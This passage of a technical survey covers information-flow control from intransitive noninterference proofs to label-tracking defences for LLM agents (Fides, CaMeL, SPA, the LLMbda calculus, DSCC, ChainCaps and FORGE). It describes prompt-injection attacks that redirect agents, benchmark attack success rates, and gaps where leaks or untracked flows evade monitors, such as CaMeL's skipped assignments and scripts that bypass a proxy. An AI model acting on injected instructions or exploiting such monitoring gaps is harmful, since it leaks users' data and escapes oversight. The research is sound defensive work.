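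Van der Meyden's own objection is that Haigh and Young's definition lets through information that no intermediary could have supplied. Suppose two departments, H₁ and H₂, each file a report with their own reviewer, D₁ and D₂, and both reviewers send to L. Compare two sequences:

```
h₁  h₂  d₁  d₂
h₂  h₁  d₁  d₂
```

Each department's action comes before its reviewer's action, so ipurge deletes nothing from either sequence. The two sequences remain different, so a machine may show L which department filed first. But D₁ is not allowed to learn anything about H₂, nor D₂ about H₁, so neither reviewer could have known the order.

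Van der Meyden's remedy, TA-security, describes the most that each domain may know about past actions. Here the latest action is at the end of the sequence:

```
ta(ε, u)     = ε
ta(α · a, u) = ta(α, u)                              if dom(a) may not interfere with u
             = ( ta(α, u), ta(α, dom(a)), a )        otherwise
```

When a permitted domain acts, u may learn that the action happened and everything the acting domain was permitted to know at that moment. A machine is TA-secure if any two sequences with the same value of ta for u look the same to u. The two filing orders give L the same value, so a TA-secure machine cannot reveal to L which came first.

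Two more definitions let the intermediary pass on only what it has observed. Van der Meyden ranks all five from strictest to most permissive and shows that no two are equivalent.

| Definition | What may reach C when B acts |
|---|---|
| Purge security | the fact that B acted, and nothing from A |
| TO-security | what B had observed before acting |
| ITO-security | also what B observes as a result of the action |
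| TA-security | everything B was permitted to know, even if B never observed it |
| Haigh and Young's definition | also the order of events that no intermediary could have known |

The difference between the middle rows matters when agent B forwards an attachment to C without opening it. TA-security accepts the transfer because the policy permitted B to read the attachment. ITO-security rejects it because C learns something that B never saw. If the company relies on B to inspect material before releasing it, TO-security is the closest match, although it cannot guarantee that B inspects the material well.

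These definitions all assume a deterministic machine. A pipeline that samples its model's output can respond differently to the same input, so it would need a definition that covers nondeterministic systems. *Intransitive Noninterference in Nondeterministic Systems* (Engelhardt, van der Meyden and Zhang) proposes several ways to extend TA-security to such systems.

### Unwinding: local conditions with a global result

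Testing the security equation directly would mean trying every possible sequence of actions. An unwinding theorem replaces this with conditions on single steps. The person verifying the system first decides, for each domain u, which states look alike to u, written s ~u t. Rushby's version for the original purge equation, adapted from Goguen and Meseguer's, then has three conditions:

1. **Output consistency.** If two states look alike to the domain performing an action, the action returns the same output in both.
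2. **Local respect.** If dom(a) may not interfere with u, then a changes nothing that u can see: s ~u step(s, a).
3. **Step consistency.** If s ~u t, then step(s, a) ~u step(t, a).

The proof compares the full run with the purged run, which both start in the same state. When both runs perform an action, step consistency keeps their states looking the same to u. When only the full run performs an action, local respect ensures that the action doesn't change what u sees. The final states therefore look the same to u, so by output consistency, u's last action returns the same result in both runs.

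For intransitive policies, Rushby weakens the third condition. If s and t look alike to both u and dom(a), then step(s, a) and step(t, a) must look alike to u. What C sees after B's action may now depend on anything B or C could see before it. Rushby checked the proof of the resulting unwinding theorem mechanically with the EHDM verification system. Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem kept full step consistency, and Rushby judges it to be either false or applicable to very few systems.

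The draft example shows how the two versions differ. Two states look alike to C if its mailbox holds 0 in both, even if the draft holds 5 in one and 9 in the other. After B copies the draft, C's mailbox holds 5 in one state and 9 in the other, so step consistency fails. The weaker condition doesn't apply to this pair, because B can see the draft and so can tell the two states apart. In the faulty machine, where C can read the draft, A's write changes something C can see, so local respect fails.

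The weaker conditions also exclude the leak that van der Meyden found. If two sequences ending in the same action by B give C the same value of ta, then before that action B's values matched across the two sequences, and so did C's. By induction, the states before the action looked alike to both B and C, so the weaker step condition makes the states after it look alike to C. A system verified by Rushby's method is therefore TA-secure, even though Rushby set out to prove only Haigh and Young's more permissive property.

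### What a check on permitted edges lacks

Rushby also applies unwinding to access control, which lets us state exactly what a hop-by-hop check can guarantee. Each domain has a set of storage locations it may observe and a set it may alter. If u may alter a location that v may observe, the policy must contain the edge u ⇝ v.

This rule is enough to guarantee Haigh and Young's property, provided that a reference monitor also meets three assumptions:

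1. An action's output depends only on locations that the acting domain may observe.
2. When an action changes a location, the new value depends only on locations that the acting domain may observe.
3. An action changes only locations that the acting domain may alter.

A hop-by-hop check can therefore enforce "only through B" without recording the data's history. However, only looking up whether B may send to C does not establish these assumptions, which concern what each transfer depends on in every state the system can reach. Suppose an agent may use a mail tool that fills in a template from a database the agent cannot read. The transfer from agent to tool is permitted, but the email's content depends on data outside the agent's view, which breaks the second assumption.

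The original purge equation also requires that whenever u ⇝ v, v can observe everything u can. With A ⇝ B and B ⇝ C, C would then be able to observe everything A can. Rushby points out that this condition forces the policy to be transitive. Fixed permissions on places therefore cannot give the second company what it wants, because B needs to both read A's records and write to C.

### The "never" reading

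In *Nontransitive Security Types for Coarse-grained Information Flow Control*, Lu and Zhang (2020) defined nontransitive noninterference for this case. Their policies apply to whole software components, where a transitive policy can imply flows that nobody intended. They enforce the definition with a type system, a set of rules that a checker applies to a program's code before it runs. The checker uses these rules to infer which components' information flows into each part of the program, then compares the result with the policy.

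*Verifying Type Soundness for Nontransitive Information Flow Security* (Zhang, 2026) states the definition for a small programming language. Each variable has the level of the component it belongs to. In(ℓ) is the set of levels with a direct arrow to ℓ, together with ℓ itself. The definition requires that, for every level ℓ, if two runs of the program start with the same values for all variables at levels in In(ℓ) and both finish, they end with the same values for all variables at level ℓ.

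In the example, In(C) is {B, C}, so changing A's data must not change anything C ends up with. Unlike the purge equation, the definition treats B's behaviour as part of the program. If B's code reads a value from A and sends it on to C, changing A's data can change what C ends up with, which violates the definition.

Zhang's main example is a confused deputy, a privileged component that a less privileged one can steer into misusing its authority. A protected Library exchanges data with a privileged Service, and the Service exchanges data with code downloaded from the internet. There is no arrow in either direction between the Library and the downloaded code. The downloaded code makes three calls to the Service:

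- It adds an entry to a log that an administrator reads by hand. The policy allows this, because the entry goes no further than the Service.
- It asks the Service to print some data, and the Service passes the data to the Library. This breaks the policy because untrusted data has influenced the Library.
- It asks for a value that the Service fetches from the Library. This also breaks the policy, since protected information has reached the downloaded code.

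A transitive policy could separate these cases by giving each variable inside the Service its own level. But the person writing the policy may not know the component's internals, and Zhang considers labelling many variables by hand difficult and error-prone.

### Reduction to sets of sources

Ahmadpanah and colleagues show that a lattice can express nontransitive noninterference, even though this kind of policy appears to abandon Denning's lattice. Their labels are sets of components, ordered by inclusion. Each component gets two labels, one for the data that originates there and one for the data it may receive.

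| Component | Label of its own data | Sources it may receive |
|---|---|---|
| A | {A} | {A} |
| B | {B} | {A, B} |
| C | {C} | {B, C} |

Anything computed from several inputs carries the union of their labels. Data may enter a component if the data's label is a subset of the sources that the component may receive. A's data may enter B because {A} is a subset of {A, B}. B may then send its own data to C, because {B} is a subset of {B, C}, but it may not forward A's data, because {A} is not a subset of {B, C}.

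Inclusion is transitive, so this is an ordinary lattice check. The table now contains the nontransitive part of the policy. The second label makes this possible, since one label per part was not enough for the HR-to-newsletter pipeline. Rushby's unwanted interpretation had already split B into a receiving part and a sending part.

The reduction also answers Denning's argument that a nontransitive policy is inconsistent. Ahmadpanah and colleagues point out that her argument assumes data loses its original classification when it moves. If a value from A became "B's data" on arrival, B could pass it to C. Source sets avoid the inconsistency because the value keeps the label {A}.

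To apply the method to an existing program, they replace each variable with three: one for its initial value, one for intermediate work and one for its final value. They prove that the original program satisfies the nontransitive policy exactly when the rewritten program satisfies ordinary noninterference for the set labels. This let them use JOANA, an existing information-flow analyser for Java, on four small example programs.

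In one example, a client component may exchange data with a bank and write to a logger, but the bank's data must not reach the logger. The client logs a customer's ID only if the account balance is positive. It never copies the balance into the log, but an entry reveals that the balance is positive. JOANA reported the leak and accepted a repaired version that logs a 1 for every access, whatever the balance.

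The order of operations can matter too. If C's variable receives A's data and a value from B then replaces it before the program ends, the final value depends only on B. Lu and Zhang's type system rejects such a program because it keeps one record for the variable throughout. The analysis by Ahmadpanah and colleagues updates the label at each assignment and accepts the program. Accepting it is safe only when nobody can see the variable before B's value replaces A's data. For programs that send messages as they run, their method checks each message when it is sent.

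With n components there are 2ⁿ possible sets, or 1,024 for ten components. A checker does not have to store them all, because it can compute inclusion directly from the sets it encounters. Some tools, such as JOANA, do require the whole lattice. For these, Ahmadpanah and colleagues describe a smaller lattice whose size grows at most with the square of the number of components, though its labels record less about where data came from.

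A monitor in a pipeline can apply the same subset test at every hop. Each test is an end-to-end check, even though it runs at a single hop, because the label lists all the sources.

Source sets alone do not express "only through B". A redacted record and a raw one both carry {A}, so the test blocks both at C. The first company would have to give its reviewer authority to remove A from the label after redaction, which is a declassification. The second company would give nobody that authority.

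### How far the proofs reach

Lu and Zhang proved by hand that their type system is sound, meaning that every program it accepts satisfies nontransitive noninterference. Zhang has since published a machine-checked version in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in automatic verifier. It is 635 lines long, and the soundness proof takes up 260 of them.

The proof uses a record, built by the type checker, of every variable that may have affected each variable in the program, directly or through a chain. For a given level ℓ, Zhang groups the variables at that level with all the variables in their records. Nothing outside this group can affect anything inside it, and the typing rules ensure that every member has a level in In(ℓ). The problem for each level therefore becomes ordinary two-level noninterference, with no need to triple the variables. This shortcut applies only to programs that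 the type system has accepted, whereas the equivalence proved by Ahmadpanah and colleagues holds for any program in their language.

Zhang's language has assignments, conditions and loops, but no method calls or classes yet. The definition also ignores what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. The intransitive reading has been applied to real systems. Zhang cites a 2013 proof by Murray and colleagues that the about 8,830 lines of C code in the seL4 operating system kernel enforce a variant of intransitive noninterference.

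All these proofs rely on program text that shows every assignment and condition. A language model's weights contain no comparable statements showing which input influenced which word of the output, so a pipeline has to obtain its source sets another way.

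## How can labels follow data through a language model?

A language model computes every token of its output from all the tokens before it, so one line in a long email may shape any word of the reply, or none of them. The safe default therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the model's context, meaning all the text it received:

label(output) = label(m₁) ⊕ label(m₂) ⊕ … ⊕ label(mₙ)

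Here m₁ to mₙ are the messages in the conversation. Once an agent has read a confidential database result and a public web page, its context is labelled (U, H), meaning untrusted and confidential. Every tool call the model requests afterwards carries the same label, even a weather lookup. The label cannot become less restrictive, because each result stays in the conversation.

Costa and colleagues measured how this rule affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. A basic agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 93% of the Slack tasks without label checks and 20% with them. Some researchers try to narrow the rule by working out which messages influenced an answer. Four other projects (Fides, CaMeL, SPA and the LLMbda calculus) instead control what enters the context of the model that chooses the actions.

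### The Fides agent loop

Fides, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, adds labels to the usual agent loop:

1. A tool returns a result with labels. One label may cover the whole result, or each field may have its own, so an email's timestamp can be trusted while its body is not.
2. The program compares each field's label with the label of the conversation. If adding a field would make the conversation's label more restrictive, the program stores the field in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
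3. The model requests a tool call, which inherits the conversation's label. Its arguments may include variable names.
4. The program replaces those names with the stored values, and each value brings its own label.
5. A policy engine checks the labels of the call and its arguments, and blocks the call if they break the tool's policy.
6. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and any stored data the tool read. Whatever the tool writes to storage gets the same label.

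Variables allow a trusted call to have untrusted arguments. If a user asks the agent to send three emails to a colleague on Slack, the request alone determines the tool and the recipient. The model can pass the emails by variable name without reading them. A policy can then require a trusted call and a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted message.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An integrity policy allows a consequential call, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A confidentiality policy allows a call to send data only to people who may read it. With the confidentiality policy alone, injected text can still trigger a call, but the call cannot send data to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. The integrity policy alone lets confidential data leave only when no untrusted text contributed to the decision, and Costa and colleagues assume that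 the user intended such a release.

### Checking a set of readers

When a confidentiality label is a set of permitted readers, the policy allows a call if everyone who can see the channel is permitted to read the data. In Microsoft's inbox example, only Alex is permitted to read the context once the agent has read the emails from both Priya and Marco, so a reply to Marco fails the check. If the agent had kept Priya's email in a variable, Alex and Marco would both still be permitted readers of the context, and the agent could have answered Marco from his own message without asking anyone.

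Microsoft has written a policy of this kind for a tool that posts in Teams channels. The policy fetches the channel's current members and finds those who aren't permitted to read the message. For example, if only Alex and Priya may read a message and the channel's members are Alex, Priya and Marco, the policy finds Marco. It then asks the user to approve the disclosure to him if the context is untrusted, but allows the post without asking if the context is trusted. This stops injected text from causing a disclosure without the user's approval, but does not prevent a disclosure when the model picks the wrong channel in a trusted context.

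### Reading through a quarantined model

A variable keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, but some model must read the text to summarize it. Fides uses a quarantined model, a second language model that has no tools and sees only a question and the variables it needs. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this division in 2023 as the dual-LLM pattern. The program stores the quarantined model's answer in a new variable, with the combined label of everything that went into it. An instruction hidden in an email can still spoil the summary, such as by making it empty, but it cannot make the quarantined model call a tool.

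This is enough for tasks that Costa and colleagues call data-independent, meaning that one fixed sequence of calls and one final response solve the task whatever the stored data contains. Summarising three emails and sending the summary to a colleague is such a task. Creating a calendar event only if one of the emails asks for a meeting is data-dependent, because the agent has to learn something from the emails before it can choose its next call. Fides can do this in five steps:

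1. Read the emails into variables.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and permit only "true" or "false" as an answer.
3. Reveal the answer to the planning model.
4. If the answer is true, ask the quarantined model to put the event details into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

Strictly speaking, step 3 makes the context untrusted. Fides therefore lets a label include the data's type, so a policy can treat a true-or-false answer differently from free text. The answer carries at most one bit, too little to hold an instruction, so the policy may allow step 5. Whoever wrote the email still controls whether the event appears and what it says.

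### What Fides achieves, and what it guarantees

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. In separate runs, they paired these tasks with attacks that hide instructions in tool results. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in the runs without attacks and the number of successful injections in the runs with them. The researchers corrected the injection counts by hand where the benchmark had misjudged a case.

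| Agent, using GPT-4o | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| Fides, no checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| Fides, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policy checks stop the attacks in both designs. Under those checks, hiding data lets Fides complete about 8 percentage points more tasks on average, and 16 points more with o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Some of the remaining failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, and stronger models should make fewer such mistakes. Others were tasks the policy is meant to block regardless of the model, such as reading a file and making the payment it describes.

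The zeros depend on how Costa and colleagues assigned the labels. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the tests do not measure what happens when a developer overlooks a dangerous source. They also left out the restricted answer types, because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

They conclude from a formal analysis that label tracking in such a loop can enforce explicit secrecy and rules about the sequence of actions so far. The definition of explicit secrecy treats the steps that a run actually performed as a function g from the stored data at the start to the stored data at the end. It requires that if two stores d₁ and d₂ agree on every public value, g(d₁) and g(d₂) also agree on every public value.

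In the earlier example of an agent that books a meeting after reading a confidential medical note, g might be "book Tuesday at ten". That action has the same effect whatever the note contains, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy even if the agent made the booking only because the note was urgent. Copying the note into a public calendar entry would violate explicit secrecy. The analysis also treats the language model as deterministic, although deployed models usually sample their answers.

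### CaMeL: code before data

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses plan-first execution: the model commits to a plan before it sees any untrusted data. A privileged model translates the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the meeting task, the program might look like this:

```
emails := read_emails(3)
found := quarantined("Is there a meeting request?", emails)
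if found then
    details := quarantined("Extract date and guests", emails)
    set_event(details)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records that `details` depends on `emails`. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), CaMeL gives values capabilities that record where the data came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies that tool's policy, which might require a payment's recipient to come from a trusted source. Such policies can express restrictions that simply comparing labels cannot, but the guarantee then depends on somebody writing every tool's policy correctly.

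For the meeting task, CaMeL and Fides produce much the same result. They differ when the emails contain something the plan does not cover, such as a request to cancel a meeting. In Fides, the planning model can read the email into its context and choose a new action, but the context then becomes untrusted and the policy may block that action. In CaMeL, the program has no branch for a cancellation, and reading the email cannot add one.

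Some requests let the data determine nearly everything the agent does. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on this task in *The LLMbda Calculus* and found that the privileged model sometimes wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents selected which branch ran. With CaMeL's policy checks switched off, attacks succeeded in two such runs, even though the privileged model had never read the file. Plan-first execution therefore offers protection only to the extent that the plan limits which actions the data can select.

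Garby and colleagues also found flaws in how CaMeL tracks labels. When a program branches on a secret, CaMeL gives the branch a program-counter label, which records what the decision to run the current step depended on. This blocks a tool call inside the branch. But an assignment inside the branch raises a variable's label only if the assignment actually runs. An example from the 1970s shows the consequence, with a as a secret that is 0 or 1:

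```
b := 1
c := 1
if a = 1 then b := 0
if b = 1 then c := 0
```

If a is 1, b becomes 0 and secret, and the program skips the last assignment, so c stays 1. If a is 0, b stays 1 and public, and c becomes 0. In both cases, c equals a but is labeled public.

A second leak arises outside the interpreter, where an ordinary Python loop lets the model try again after a policy blocks a run. Nothing tracks the information revealed by the block. One blocked run can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated runs can reveal all of it. CaMeL censors the error messages that return to the model, but without a formal guarantee.

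*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to Python, because its dynamic types, exceptions and ability to inspect running code make flows hard to analyse. It recommends instead a small language designed for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

### SPA: labels that outlast a request

SPA, built by Girrens and Wang, uses a small language of this kind and extends tracking to agents that remember earlier requests. In their example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details. The invoice contains an account number that an attacker chose. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the agent stored the number without its label, the number looks like the agent's own data.

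SPA calls the planning model once per request. The resulting plan can use only six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, ask a quarantined model, show something to the user, branch on a condition, or loop over a list. A checker checks the whole plan before any tool runs. If the plan passes, an interpreter executes it exactly as written.

SPA stores each result as a value, a label attached to that value, and a description. During later planning, the model receives only the description, such as "invoice details from Monday's request", which an earlier plan supplied before its tools ran. A plan made on Tuesday can therefore name the invoice and retrieve it. Retrieval restores the "untrusted" label, so the checker rejects the plan if the payment tool requires trusted input.

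The checker uses the program-counter label, pc, to catch implicit flows. For a step that uses the values x₁ to xₙ,

label(step) = pc ⊕ label(x₁) ⊕ … ⊕ label(xₙ).

Inside a branch with condition p, pc becomes pc ⊕ label(p). Consider the medical note again:

```
note := read_medical_note()
if note.urgent then
    book_meeting("Tuesday", "10:00")
```

The day and time are public, but pc is confidential inside the branch, so the booking is confidential too. If the booking tool accepts only public data and other people can see the calendar, SPA rejects the plan, whereas explicit secrecy would have accepted it.

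The checker examines both branches of a condition, whichever one would run. A variable created inside a branch also disappears at the end of that branch, so nobody can write the a, b, c program above in SPA's language. Because the check happens before execution, a rejection cannot reveal anything about data that the plan has not yet read.

| | Fides | CaMeL | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the planning model runs | after each tool result | before execution, and again after an error | once per request |
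| How it handles a result that changes the next step | reveals part of the result and plans again | follows branches written in advance | follows branches written in advance |
| Confidential data that affects only a decision | not tracked | tracked, except through assignments that do not run | tracked on both sides of each branch |

This strictness reduces the number of tasks SPA completes. Girrens and Wang tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. Without label checks, SPA completed 53.0% of the tasks, and 0.4% of 949 attacks succeeded. With label checks, no attack succeeded, but completion fell to 29.0%. Planning before reading had already stopped nearly every attack. The label checks stopped the remaining four, all in the banking task where the agent follows a file's instructions, but they also rejected about half of all plans. SPA rejects a tool call if any argument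 is untrusted, whereas a Fides policy can allow an untrusted message body if the recipient is trusted.

Girrens and Wang tested memory by splitting the AgentDojo tasks into sequences of two to five requests. With label checks on, SPA completed 35.3% of these sequences. When a later request needed a result stored in an earlier step, the later plan retrieved it in 89.9% of cases, so hiding stored values from the planning model did not prevent their reuse. The evidence on security is weaker, because only 0.6% of attacks succeeded even with the checks off and stored values shown to the planning model. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack was a weak test of instructions that take effect only during a later request.

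### What the LLMbda calculus proves

Debenedetti and colleagues left a formal proof about CaMeL to future work. Garby and colleagues provide one for a different system, the LLMbda calculus. This small programming language extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations for conversing with a model. A program can send a message, receive a reply, work in a temporary copy of the conversation, or clear the conversation. A few lines of code can then implement a quarantined model by copying the conversation, clearing the copy, asking about the untrusted text, and returning the labelled answer.

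The conversation has a label that combines the labels of all messages sent. Code in a reply runs with the conversation's label as its program-counter label. The language also forbids a program from adding to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on a secret. CaMeL has no similar rule for variables, so the a, b, c program leaks there.

The main theorem is a form of noninterference for programs with random outcomes. Take two starting states that look the same to an observer and differ only in hidden data. Let μ(q) and ν(q) be the probabilities that each leads to the visible outcome q. These may add up to less than 1, and the missing probability is the chance that the run never finishes. The theorem states that some ω exists, with a total of at most 1, such that for every q

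μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q).

If both runs always finish, μ and ν must be equal, and the observer learns nothing. If they sometimes fail to finish, the definition leaves room for a leak. Suppose one secret produces "yes" half the time and the other produces "no" half the time, and both runs otherwise never finish. Setting ω to one half for each answer satisfies the condition, yet an observer who sees an answer knows the secret. Garby and colleagues prove a limit on such leaks:

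½ Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ ½ (chance that the first run never finishes + chance that the second never finishes).

Both sides equal one half in this example, so the leak is as large as the theorem permits. A run that a policy check blocks counts as one that never finishes, so the guarantee is weaker for an agent whose policy often blocks it.

The theorem covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during the run. It does not assume that the model behaves well. Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step, and the interpreter they verified is the one that runs the agents. Several assumptions remain:

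- The model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation so far.
- Whoever writes the tool library labels every source correctly and puts a check at every sensitive sink.
- The program contains all the tools and data sources. Garby and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since real agents use outside services.

The calculus also lets a program endorse untrusted data. This weakens the protection against untrusted influence, but Garby and colleagues prove that it cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

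They built an agent called Randori in the language and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each repeated three times. With GPT-5.2 and label checks on, Randori completed 75% of the runs. CaMeL completed 67% without policy checks and 37.5% with them. The results with checks on are not directly comparable, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and may endorse data in its plans. With Qwen3.7-plus, removing endorsement lowered Randori's completion rate from 75% to 62.5%.

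Only two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. In both cases the user had asked the agent to pay according to a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Garby and colleagues also found that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so planning before reading generally stops it without any labels. Only the other 47 really test the label checks, so a perfect score on the benchmark is weaker evidence for label tracking than it looks.

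### From research to products

By 2026 developers could install some of these mechanisms, though mostly as experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Fides was available in Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building agents. Developers have to switch Fides on. It includes hidden variables and a quarantined model that can answer only one question at a time.

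The product's labels are coarser than those in the research. According to Microsoft's documentation, confidentiality has three levels: public, private and user identity. These levels cannot express that Priya may read a message and Marco may not. The documentation also says that unlabelled tool results default to untrusted and public, and that this default "fails closed". That is true for integrity, but the default fails open for confidentiality because the system treats an unlabelled private source as public.

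Microsoft has also worked with GitHub on experimental support in Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. It enforces policies for selected tools from GitHub's server, which can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. Trusting private repositories assumes that everyone who can write to them is trustworthy. According to pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), an entry in an index of Go software, the package only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them.

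Wider use depends on different suppliers' tools and agents using the same labels. Many of them communicate through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting agents to tools. A March post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project listed a proposal for trust and sensitivity annotations as a draft. The standard already lets a tool describe its own behaviour, for example as read-only, but clients should treat these descriptions as untrusted hints by default. A label from an unknown server would raise the same problem, because a policy check based on it is reliable only if whoever attached the label can be trusted.

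## How does a check follow data across tools and agents?

A monitor at the last hop needs some information about the earlier hops to keep HR data off the web. The designs published in 2026 differ mainly in how much of this information they keep. Kaptein and colleagues' framework lets a policy take into account every step so far and the state of the whole organisation.

Such a policy can cover violations that no single agent commits. In one example, a financial firm keeps its advisory and trading agents on opposite sides of an information barrier. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, delegates a task to the trading agent, and then has both the answer and the restricted data. Each agent follows its own rules, so a monitor can find the breach only by looking at both agents' paths.

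The framework is conceptual and comes without experiments. Working monitors replace the full path with something easier to check:

- nothing at all, so the check sees only the current hop
- one sensitivity level for the whole session
- a set of remaining permissions for each value
- a graph of which events depended on which

One morning's work in the HR-to-newsletter pipeline can show the difference. The newsletter agent tries to publish three posts, and it and the summary agent start a new conversation for each:

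1. a digest of a press release
2. a digest of the analyst's work on the HR records
3. a digest of another press release

The company wants to publish posts 1 and 3 and block post 2. A check based only on the current hop allows all three, because the newsletter agent has permission to publish.

### One level for the whole session

The Dynamic Security Control Compositor (DSCC) checks a session before it starts and again while it runs. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a policy. The policy states the highest sensitivity the tool handles (Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted), whether the tool sends data outside, whether its data must stay inside, and which network zones it may run in.

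Before the session starts, DSCC combines the policies of all the tools the agent wants to use. The session's level is the highest among them:

C = max(C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ)

Here C₁ to Cₙ are the tools' levels and C₀ is the level of the input data, if known. If any tool has a ban on sending data outside, the ban applies to the whole session. The session may use only the zones that every tool permits. DSCC has to check all the tools together, because checking them in pairs can miss a conflict. If three tools permit zones {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3}, every pair shares a zone, but no zone is permitted by all three.

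DSCC rejects any session that combines a level of Confidential or above with a tool that sends data outside. Its default clearance mode also rejects every tool whose level is below the session's, while the alternative taint mode drops this requirement. In both modes, adding a tool never loosens the combined policy.

While the session runs, DSCC looks up the sensitivity of each item the agent opens and raises the session's level to match. It also records whether any item is barred from leaving the organisation. If one is, DSCC blocks the next outbound call and ends the session. In one example, an agent can look up product prices and then query salary data, but is blocked when it tries to upload a file to the cloud.

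If the HR records carry such a ban, this runtime rule allows post 1, blocks post 2, and also prevents post 3 because the session has ended. With the advance check on, even post 1 would fail, since the session includes both a Confidential HR tool and a publishing tool. The company would have to run the HR work and the newsletter in separate sessions. If someone then passed an HR digest to the newsletter session, C₀ would carry over the digest's level and DSCC would reject the session.

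Schneider and colleagues tested the advance check on a catalogue of 32 tools governed by 16 policies. Clearance mode blocked 79.2% of policy pairs and 95.5% of triples, while taint mode blocked 42.5% and 60.5%. These figures count policy combinations, not attacks stopped or tasks completed, and they depend on the catalogue. In taint mode, the 12 internal policies can be combined with one another, and so can the three public outbound policies. A session can't mix the two groups, so an agent can't read an internal wiki page and post to Slack in the same session.

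The advance check would also have rejected the salary example, because the catalogue lists the database tool as Confidential and the upload tool as sending data outside. With these policies, the runtime check matters mainly when a tool opens something more sensitive than its declared level.

*APPA* (2026) also keeps a label for the whole session that can only become stricter. It supports tools that nobody has labelled yet. Missing labels can cause it to block more calls, but any call it allows would also pass with complete labels.

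### Permissions that only shrink

A session level blocks post 3 because it doesn't record which data went into which digest. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead gives each value its own budget, the set of sinks that value may still reach. Each permission in the budget specifies an operation and its scope, such as sending to one web address or writing inside one folder.

When a tool t turns inputs x₁ to xₖ into an output y, the output's budget is

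B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ).

Pass(t) is the most that the tool's output may ever be allowed to do, as stated in the tool's manifest, a file that describes its effects. A value can keep or lose permissions along the chain, but it can never gain one. In the newsletter pipeline, with tools that remove nothing themselves, the budgets might be:

```
HR records       {internal}
press release    {internal, web}
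HR digest        {internal}
press digest     {internal, web}
mixed digest     {internal} ∩ {internal, web} = {internal}
```

Publishing requires "web", so the monitor allows posts 1 and 3 and blocks post 2. The monitor cannot determine which parts of a conversation influenced the model's answer, so it also keeps a budget for the whole conversation. Once the HR analysis has entered a conversation, everything the model writes there is limited to {internal}, so the monitor would have blocked post 3 if the agents had not started new conversations.

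Jiang and colleagues prove a property they call non-amplification: if ChainCaps allows a call to a sink without an authorised exception, the initial budget of every source that contributed to the call included that sink. The proof works backwards from the call. ChainCaps allows the call only if the budgets of all its inputs include permission for the sink. Each of those budgets is the intersection of earlier budgets, so the earlier budgets also included the permission, and so on back to the sources. ChainCaps therefore checks the flow end to end using a simple set operation at each step.

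They also argue that labels are poorly suited to such policies. With m independent sinks there are 2ᵐ possible sets of permissions, so a system would need 2ᵐ separate labels, while a budget needs only m bits. This objection is fair for a single scale such as Public to Restricted, but not for set labels, which can also use one bit per member. Denning's categories and the reader sets in Fides already work this way, and Fides also merges reader sets by intersection. The large advantage over Fides in a replay of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence about the full Fides system, because the comparison reduced Fides to one scalar label per value.

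The main test used 56 attack tasks and 26 harmless ones, with three runs on each of five models. Without ChainCaps, attacks succeeded in 25–68% of runs, depending on the model. With it, they succeeded in 0–4.8%, and the agents still completed 96–100% of the harmless tasks. But ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45% of a set of more difficult harmless scenarios, or 20% when it reset the conversation's budget between tasks.

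Most of the remaining attacks moved data where ChainCaps couldn't track it. ChainCaps is a proxy, a program placed between the agent and its tools, and can monitor only what passes between them. If an agent writes a script and runs it later, or passes data from one shell command to another, ChainCaps may not detect that the two steps are connected.

### A graph of what depended on what

A budget records what a value may still do, but not how the value was produced. Some rules need that history, such as one that requires a supervisor to approve a request before an agent makes it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps this history as a graph. The monitor was introduced in February as PCAS and later renamed FORGE.

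Each message, tool call and tool result becomes an event in the graph. The monitor links each new event to the earlier events it depends on. It links a model's reply to every message in the conversation the model received. Before an agent acts, the monitor checks the proposed action and everything it depends on against the policy.

Policies are written in a language based on Datalog, in which a program derives new facts from known ones. The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". For the newsletter, a policy could define dependence in two lines and add one denial rule:

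```
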